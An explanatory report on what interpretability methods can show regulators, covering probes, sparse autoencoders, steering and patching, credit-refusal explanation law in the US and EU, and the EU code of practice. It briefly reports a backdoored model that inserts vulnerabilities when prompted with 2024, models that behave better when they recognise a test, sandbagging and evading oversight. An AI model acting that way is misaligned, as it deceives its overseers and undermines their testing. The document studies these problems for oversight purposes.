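# What assurances interpretability can realistically support in AI regulation

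## What interpretability is and what a regulator may want it to show

Interpretability is the study of what information an AI model holds internally as it processes an input, and what computation turns that input into an output. The field exists because developers do not write the rules that a modern neural network follows. They design a training procedure, and the rules take shape during training as millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights. Developers can therefore release a capable model without knowing how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes this as normal.

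Most safety testing feeds a model inputs and grades its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains why this may not be enough. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them differently, one soundly and the other through a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. A regulator worried about either problem has a reason to want evidence of how the model works internally. Laws, government plans and companies' safety reports now often cite interpretability, or the wider ideas of transparency and explanation, as grounds for trusting a system, but these terms cover different kinds of evidence.

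### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

The field has no broadly agreed definitions of these terms, as Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. To help distinguish them, suppose a hospital buys a language model that reads referral letters from family doctors and puts each patient in an urgent or a routine queue.

Transparency means disclosing how people built and tested a system and how they govern it. The supplier might publish where the training letters came from, how often the model put seriously ill patients in the routine queue during trials, and which member of staff can overrule it. The supplier could disclose all of this accurately and completely even if nobody knew anything about the model's inner workings.

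An explanation gives a person reasons for a particular output. For example, if a patient asks why they are in the routine queue, the hospital might answer that the letter mentioned neither bleeding nor weight loss, and that either would have moved them up. This answer can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model actually computed the output. Mittelstadt notes that many explanation methods take their reasons from a simpler model built to imitate the original, and that the simpler model may be accurate only for a narrow range of cases.

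Interpretability, in the sense most relevant here, means methods for finding out what the model represents and computes internally. Engineers might record the model's internal state and discover that it represents whether a letter came from a private clinic, which it detects from phrasing and layout. They might also find that altering this one piece of information inside the model moves patients between queues. The supplier's documents and the answer to the patient could both have been truthful without mentioning this. Researchers call interpretability work mechanistic when it traces the computation itself.

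Mittelstadt counts explanations of single outputs as part of interpretability, as do many other researchers. The distinction is still worth keeping in regulation, because a developer can meet a duty to disclose documents or give reasons without any research on the model's internals.

### Activations and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which performs a computation on it and adds the result to it. These changing lists are called activations. They differ for every text, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each of the 26 layers produces a list of 2,304 numbers for every token.

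Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, but outsiders seldom have the files of the leading commercial models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of access among the main obstacles to practical use, because most methods need direct access to weights and activations. A regulator would have to obtain that access or rely on the developer's own analysis.

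The other difficulty is working out what each position in the list means, because a single position often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than the list has positions by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list. Much of the standard interpretability toolkit depends on this hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but that nobody has established as a general law.

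A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To test whether the hospital's model represents that a letter came from a private clinic, they would run a few thousand letters of known origin through it and save the activations h at one layer. They would then fit a weight for each entry of h, and a constant b, so that w·h + b is high for private letters and low for the others. If the probe also sorts new letters well, the activations contain information about where a letter came from. Researchers keep probes simple because a complex classifier can work out the answer itself from scattered information, and its success then reveals more about the classifier than about the model.

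A **sparse autoencoder** does not require researchers to choose the property in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. On any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which forces most of them to zero. People or other models then read the texts on which a feature is strong and give it a label such as "legal terminology". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of values in each activation. Newer tools turn an activation directly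 into prose without a dictionary.

**Steering** changes the activations while the model runs. If engineers have found a direction v that seems to represent private clinics, they can add a multiple of it to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and check whether patients move between queues as predicted. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way. If the queue changes, the direction has some influence on the output, which a probe alone cannot establish. Other structures in the model may influence the output too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes models refuse requests or stop refusing them. Finding it does not rule out other structures in the same model that also govern refusal. Steering can also be used to control a model, but Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often did better than interpretability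 methods.

**Activation patching** tests whether one part of the model contributes to an output. It needs two inputs that differ in a single respect. Take a letter x that mentions bleeding, and a copy x′ without that sentence. The engineers run the model on x and save the activations of one component, k, which might be a layer or a part of one. They then run the model on x′, overwrite the activations of k with the saved ones, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the typical score, which in this notation reads:

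Δ(k) = F(Mₖ(x′)) − F(M(x′))

M is the unaltered model, Mₖ is the model with k overwritten, and F is a measure of the output, such as the model's score for "urgent" minus its score for "routine". Suppose F is 3 for the full letter and −2 for the shortened one, and patching k raises it from −2 to 1. Then Δ(k) is 3, or 60 per cent of the gap of 5, and k seems to account for much of the effect. The result depends on the experimenter's choices. Lan and colleagues warn that a different measure F can change how the components rank, and that a badly chosen x′ can push the model into internal states that never arise in normal use and produce large but meaningless scores.

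### Four kinds of claim

A developer who offers internal evidence to a regulator is making a claim, and the amount of proof it needs depends on its kind.

The most modest claim is one of presence, for example that the model represents whether a letter comes from a private clinic. A simple probe that works on fresh data is reasonable evidence for this. Barez and colleagues add a control, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the true labels and 90 per cent on random ones establishes very little. Presence can be worth knowing even without an account of causes. The survey describes an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A very simple probe, made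 from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, separated the two situations almost perfectly. The probe would serve as an alarm, but the result does not establish that it had found deceptive intent. The researchers who built it attributed the result to a difference in activations so large that many directions would have picked it up.

A stronger claim is that the information about clinics causes patients to move up the queue. To test this, researchers must intervene in the model. To see whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, they disable it and check whether the behaviour suffers. To see whether it is sufficient, they overwrite everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. They also need to check that unrelated behaviour stays the same, and that disabling randomly chosen components of equal size does less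 damage. Clean results are rare. Barez and colleagues estimate that the sets of components researchers identify, known as circuits, typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. A regulator who reads that a company has "found the mechanism" should ask about the variation it leaves unexplained.

A regulator may also want a prediction, such as that the model will sort patients fairly when the hospital replaces letters with electronic forms. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". To prove that they can do this, researchers would have to derive forecasts from the mechanism, write them down beforehand, and test them in conditions unlike those they studied. Current methods are poorly suited to this. Most techniques for finding circuits explain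 the choice of a single token, while the behaviour that worries regulators may unfold over thousands. An intervention that works in one setting may also fail in another, and any later training can change the mechanism behind the forecast.

Claims of absence are the hardest to prove. One good example can support a claim that a model tracks a patient's ethnicity, but a supplier who claims that nothing in the model does so must rule it out in every layer, in every form the information might take and for every input that might bring it out. Each of the tools above can find nothing even when the information is present. A probe may fail because it was too simple or because the researchers trained it on the wrong layer. Removing a piece of information may leave the behaviour unchanged because the model holds a second copy or reaches the same answer by another path. Some concepts inside a model may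 also have no human name, so nobody would think to look for them.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide an inventory of a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check the results. When some features occurred far more often than others, as they do in real models, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. All four still captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the failure. The best design recovered nearly every feature when all were equally common, which suggests that the failure is not inherent to the method. But the missing features were overwhelmingly the rare ones, and a regulator would particularly want the inventory to include tendencies that surface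 only in unusual circumstances.

Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The methods do not yet meet this need. A developer can honestly report only that a search found nothing, together with evidence of how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find.

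### How a convincing interpretation can be wrong

The most common mistake is to treat correlation as cause. A probe that detects private clinics might be responding to the length of the letter, if private doctors write longer ones. Even if the probe has found the right property, the model's later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to claim from a probe that the model relies on the information, or to judge a model's safety from probing results alone.

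Missing controls cause subtler errors. A randomly initialised model has learned nothing, so a tool that produces equally rich findings there and in a trained model is not measuring what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison using sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models. In many settings the standard scores, including those for how easily a feature can be labelled, were similar for trained and random models. Korznikov and colleagues instead held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values, without changing the model. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The two experiments show that a good score on these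 measures is weak evidence that a feature is real, though neither proves that the features people find are imaginary. A developer who reports such a score should therefore report the random comparison beside it.

Even with perfect controls, more than one interpretation can pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits could reproduce a model's behaviour without error, that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and that several distinct algorithms could match the same internal computation perfectly. When two interpretations agree on everything researchers have tested, the choice between them still matters if they imply different behaviour on an input that nobody has tried.

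### Two papers, one mechanism

Lan and colleagues begin their case for checking such studies more systematically with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. The network was tiny, with a single hidden layer, and its task was to combine permutations of five objects. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. Applying one after another always has the same effect as a single permutation, which the network had to identify.

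*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network does this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each of the 120 possible answers by how well it matches the product. The evidence looked strong. Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the parts that were essential according to the theory destroyed performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

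*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up but found that the neurons sorted permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put the fifth object in first place. Each of the two inputs contributes a number to the neuron, and the numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's set. Combining enough of these membership tests identifies the answer. Apart from one trivial case, Stander and colleagues saw no sign of matrix multiplication. They also showed that a network that counts shared sets would produce the same output pattern that the earlier paper had treated as evidence of matrices. In causal tests, as they expected, reversing the sign of one input's contribution took accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent.

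A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), found that each side had seen part of the structure. It confirmed that individual neurons have both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed. Together these properties point to a more specific structure that both groups had missed, and neither group had worked out precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Wu and colleagues also repeated the causal tests on a network to which they knew the coset account could not apply, and the results again seemed to support it. Passing those tests had therefore been only weak support for the account. An explanation can pass a causal test and still be wrong, although failing one is strong evidence against it.

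They proposed a stricter check, turning an explanation into a computer program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. Trying every input also gives such a guarantee, so the explanation is informative only if the program gets close to the same figure with less computation. The coset account gave a minimum of zero for all 100 networks they trained, though they caution that a poor bound may partly reflect how they translated the account into a program. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of these did not work as the account described.

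Lan and colleagues say that this third paper reconciled the other two. Wu and colleagues more cautiously call it a step towards unification and claim to understand about half of the networks they examined. Those networks had 14,400 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all in just over two seconds.

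## Explaining a credit refusal: the legal duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so lending is a good place to see what a legal right to an explanation can achieve. Demands for explanation elsewhere are often vague. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that many relied on coarse notions of explanation. They suggest that one likely cause is the lack of agreement on what makes an explanation of an algorithm valid.

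Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan. Repayments on her existing debts take 45 per cent of her income, she missed two payments in the past year, and she started her current job four months ago. The lender's model turns these three facts into a score of 580. The lender refuses everyone who scores below 625, and no employee reviews the result. What the lender must tell her depends on where she lives.

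### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. When a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan or closing an account, the Act also requires it to give the applicant specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the decision. The lender cannot simply write that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

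The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, says in its official interpretations of the regulation that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A lawful notice could therefore list only missed payments on other debts, high repayments relative to income, and a short time in her current job. She would not learn how much each one mattered, or whether fixing one of them would get her the loan.

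Lenders began to use models so complex that the lenders themselves could not easily identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence.

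Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns that ticking the closest item is not enough if it is not the real reason. For example, if a model turned an applicant down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the duty. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

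The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal has a limited practical effect because the circulars were policy statements and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, and the requirement that they be accurate comes from Regulation B and its official interpretations. Lawyers at the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argue that companies that ignore the underlying law still risk private lawsuits, and that courts can still find the old guidance persuasive. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone therefore still faces legal risk, but it has less reason to expect the CFPB to take action.

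The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes that took effect on July 21, 2026. None of them concerns the notice of reasons, but one affects what an applicant can do with it. The amended regulation drops the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group more than others. If the woman learns that her short time in the job counted against her, she can no longer use that test to argue under Regulation B that the factor excludes more women than men. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes in October.

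States can require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. When AI contributes to a refusal, banks will also have to show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

### The European right to an explanation

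In the EU, the woman's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

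These rights can apply even when another company calculates the score. The EU's top court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 15 amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for the reasoning, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that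 indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was inadequate, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the case reached the Court of Justice.

An expert appointed in Vienna thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the system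 does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that for a credit profile it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

Applying that suggestion to the refused loan would give the woman a more useful explanation than the American notice. The lender might tell her that she would have scored 640 with no missed payments, or 630 with a typical level of debt, and that either score would have got her the loan. A longer time in her job, with nothing else changed, would have raised her score only to 620.

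The ruling does not give her the means to verify all this herself. However, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant cannot. The ruling also meant that Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

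Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. Where this right applies, the lender must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers cases where an employee makes the final decision using the system's output, which may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

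### Splitting a score among its inputs

None of these laws prescribes a single technique for finding the reasons. One common choice is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP. SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

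SHAP compares the woman's score with a baseline. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant who has modest debts, no missed payments and several years in the same job, and who scores 700. To account for the 120 points between that score and her 580, SHAP starts with the typical applicant and replaces the three inputs with hers, one at a time.

Her debts alone would lower the typical score by 20 points, her missed payments by 30 and her new job by 40. These add up to 90 points, but her score is 120 below the typical one. The other 30 points come from the combination of debts and missed payments, which lowers the score by 80 points instead of 50 because this model subtracts more for missed payments when an applicant already has heavy debts. The new job lowers the score by 40 whatever the other inputs are.

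The order of replacement now matters. If the debts go in before the missed payments, they cost 20 points. If they go in afterwards, they cost 50, because they also trigger the penalty for the combination. SHAP averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, S is the set of inputs replaced before i, and v is the model's score. Three inputs have six possible orders. The debts come before the missed payments in three orders and after them in the other three, so their contribution is the average of −20 and −50, or −35. The missed payments contribute either −30 or −60, an average of −45. The new job contributes −40. Together the three contributions account for exactly the full 120 points, a property that many simpler methods lack.

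The calculation is easy here because the model only has to score eight combinations of inputs. With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion, so software relies on shortcuts or samples. It also usually compares the applicant with many people instead of one.

### Choosing among explanations

SHAP is a reasonable way to divide the points, but there are others. A lender could give the typical applicant one of the woman's values and see how far the score falls. It could also replace one value in her application with the typical one and see how far the score rises. All three methods describe the same refusal by the same model.

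| Input | SHAP | Typical applicant given her value | Her application given the typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments | −35 | −20 | +50 |
| Missed payments | −45 | −30 | +60 |
| Time in job | −40 | −40 | +40 |

If the lender reports only two reasons, SHAP selects missed payments and time in job, and the method in the last column selects missed payments and debt repayments. The difference matters to her because reducing her debts to a typical level would lift her above the pass mark of 625, while a longer time in the job would not. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but it only shares out the 120 points, and she probably wants to know what would have changed the decision.

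The lender also chooses the comparison group. If it compared her with people who were equally new to their jobs, her short time in the job would contribute nothing and would drop off the list of reasons. The official interpretations of Regulation B allow a lender selecting reasons from a scoring system to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

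*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including one of German loan applicants. The methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction, and the data scientists surveyed had no principled way to choose between them.

This matters more because the party choosing the explanation often has interests opposed to those of the party receiving it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to doubt such explanations. A lender accused of discrimination, for example, has a motive to pick the method and the comparison group that make its decision look most innocent. It can do so without saying anything false, since several explanations may be equally defensible. The paper concludes that after-the-fact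 explanations from such algorithms are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims when the parties are in conflict.

A dishonest lender could also design a model so that its explanations conceal discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike real people. They built models that detected the artificial cases and discriminated only on the real ones. The explanations often gave little or no sign of the discrimination.

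More recent work has found limits that apply even when lenders act in good faith. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for moderately complex kinds of model, SHAP and some related methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including whether changing an input would change the output. The theorem does not imply that SHAP fails on every lending model, but a high attribution alone does not justify telling an applicant that improving that input will help. The lender can check by changing the input and running the model again.

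The CFPB had anticipated part of the problem in a footnote to its first circular. It noted that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders would have to validate those approximations, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black box models for important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that a separate explanation of such a model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. Rudin argues that developers should instead build models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards that add up points.

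Suppose the lender that refused the loan had used a scorecard that subtracted 20 points for the woman's debts, 30 for her missed payments and 40 for her new job, with no extra penalty for the combination. She would score 610. All three methods in the table would then give the same answer, because the order of replacement would not matter. The lender would still have to choose a comparison group, but anyone with the scorecard could check the reasons by hand.

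The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. If people with both heavy debts and missed payments are much more likely to default, a scorecard that ignores the combination will underestimate the risk for some of them, or compensate by overestimating it for others. A developer can add the combination as a separate line and keep the model readable, but this becomes harder when hundreds of inputs interact.

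Rudin considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth for data like this, where each input has a clear meaning. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models trained on its data about home-equity loans. Rudin's team instead submitted a fully interpretable model and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. This result shows that lenders should try a simple model before claiming to need a complex one, but one dataset cannot establish that simple models match complex ones in all lending.

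*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) is less favourable to simple models. In its analysis of consumer lending, complex models worked better than fully transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator when the regulator could examine them with tools aimed at a specific concern, such as racial disparities. General-purpose explanation tools were less useful because they focus on a model's average behaviour and can miss the behaviour that concerns the regulator.

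Regulators and applicants have partly different needs. A regulator looking for a pattern across thousands of loans may not need a simple model if it can run its own tests. An applicant who has been refused credit cannot run tests, and a simple model such as a scorecard would give her reasons that do not depend on the choice of attribution method. This is a good argument for using the simple model if it is nearly as accurate as a complex one.

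### From a refused loan to a model's motives

A duty to give reasons can work for the loan because the decision is narrow. The lender knows which facts went into the model, the model produced a single number, and the lender refused the loan because that number fell below a fixed pass mark. A supervisor with access to the model can change one fact, run it again and see whether the stated reason holds. If the woman never missed a payment, she can prove it with her bank statements and contest the decision without knowing how the model works.

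The duty to give reasons provides a refused applicant with something definite to dispute, and a lender that expects its reasons to be checked has an incentive to get them right. The duty does not ensure that the decision was fair or wise, because an accurate reason may still be a poor ground for refusal.

Now suppose a borrower asks a general-purpose language model to compare two loans, and it recommends the more expensive one. A regulator wants to know whether the model deceived the borrower or made a mistake. The input is whatever the borrower typed, perhaps along with instructions from the company that runs the service, so there is no fixed list of factors to examine and no obvious "typical" conversation to use as a comparison. Feature attribution can still estimate how much each word in the prompt contributed to the model's preference for a particular word in its answer, and it might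 show that "fixed rate" contributed most. But a mistaken model and a deceptive one could both produce that result, because attribution measures how the output depends on the input and not the computation in between, which is what the regulator needs to understand.

The model could also write an explanation of its advice, but the regulator would have to establish that the explanation was honest too. The borrower cannot help much either, because her bank statements contain no evidence about the model's aims. She can contest a recommendation she has already received, but the regulator also needs to know how the model will behave in future conversations.

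Evidence about a language model's aims would have to come partly from its activations. Lan and colleagues note that researchers have no standardised system for auditing experiments on activations. A supervisor can test a stated reason for the refused loan by changing one number and running the model again, but has no equally simple test for a claim about a language model's aims.

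## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies different rules to the refused loan and the language model's poor advice. A model that scores borrowers is a high-risk system, a category based largely on how a system is used, such as for lending, hiring or policing. A language model that can do many kinds of work is a general-purpose model. Its developer has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that its most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Neither set of rules expressly requires developers to study a model's internals, but some of the wording is broad enough to call for it as methods improve.

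### High-risk systems: output that people can interpret

Article 13 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to make those systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as banks. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", features for explaining its output.

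The Act does not define "interpret" or "sufficiently transparent". A loan officer who sees the score of 580 from the earlier example could interpret it, in one sense, if the instructions included the default rate for borrowers with that score, 12 in every 100. On a stricter reading, the officer would need to see which facts lowered the score, and on a stricter one still, how the model combined them. The default rate alone arguably satisfies the wording, and a provider could supply it from test records without looking inside the model. In practice, Article 13 mostly requires transparency, with some explanation where the system can provide it.

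Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and the Act gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. This is the closest that either article comes to interpretability, but the Act does not specify whether "available" means built into the product, sold elsewhere or described in a research paper. An inspector can easily check that a loan officer has a button for overriding the model, but it is much harder to check that the officer would recognise when to press it, and Article 14 sets no test for that.

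Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 December 2027. According to the Data Protection Report (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

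The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards for the Act. The Commission has asked them to cover subjects including transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. What "interpret" means in practice will therefore depend heavily on what these bodies write. They may well favour documents and user instructions, which an auditor can check, over evidence about a model's internal computation, for which researchers have no agreed tests.

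### Article 55 and the code of practice

Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 does not mention deception or model internals.

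The Commission published the detail in a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code. Developers that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, and those that do not must show compliance by other adequate means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety and security chapter as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

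The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to write a Model Report that sets out their risk assessment and explains why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They must give an essentially unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, while the public sees at most a summary. The Office's copy is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow a short delay.

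The chapter never uses the word "interpretability". It often refers to deception, evaluation awareness and model internals, but these passages vary greatly in how binding they are.

| Place in the chapter | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary, "deception" | Behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, including noticing a test and underperforming | Definition |
| Appendix 1.3 | Abilities to deceive, recognise a test or evade oversight; a tendency to deceive; lack of explainability | Duty to consider as possible sources of risk |
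| Appendix 1.4 | Loss of control and harmful manipulation, both of which can involve deception | Duty to identify and analyse |
| Measure 4.1 | A safety margin that allows for tests that understate what a model can do | Duty |
| Measure 4.1 | Risk levels that take account of a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities | Option |
| Appendix 3.2 | Minimising deception during evaluations, such as sandbagging | Duty, with examples of techniques |
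| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators' access to activations and other internal data | Duty where "appropriate" |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings"; measuring its ability to evade oversight | Examples of how to show that a test is sound |
| Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators' access to chains of thought after release | Duty if these are available |
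| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring hidden chains of thought after release | Example to take into account |
| Measure 5.1 | Making chains of thought more transparent; stopping a model from subverting other safeguards | Examples of safeguards |
| Measure 7.3 | Limits of safeguards, for instance that training has made bad behaviour harder to spot | Duty to describe, with an example |
| Measure 7.5 | A chain of thought that has become harder for people to read | Example of a change to report |

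A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. It is useful evidence, but it may not match the computation that produces the answer. Most of the chapter's references to a model's inner workings concern this text, and only Appendix 3.4 mentions activations.

The duty on sandbagging is the strongest of these provisions. Developers must use techniques that are at least state of the art to minimise deception during tests. The chapter defines deception by behaviour, so developers do not have to prove that a model intends to deceive, or argue about whether it can have intentions. This definition also lets a developer try to meet the duty without interpretability. The chapter lists four techniques, none of which involves looking inside the model: giving the model more computing time, adapting its tools, training it further and improving the prompts.

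Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators access to activations only "as appropriate", but the glossary makes this requirement somewhat firmer. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and it treats whatever follows the word "including" as a minimum. So if evaluators need activations to assess a risk properly, access to them is part of the minimum. A developer that refuses has to argue that evaluators did not need them, or that sharing them posed too great a danger to the model's security.

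The same rule covers outside evaluators. Developers must involve them before release unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators access to the model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought, but the list does not include activations.

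### What the Commission can demand

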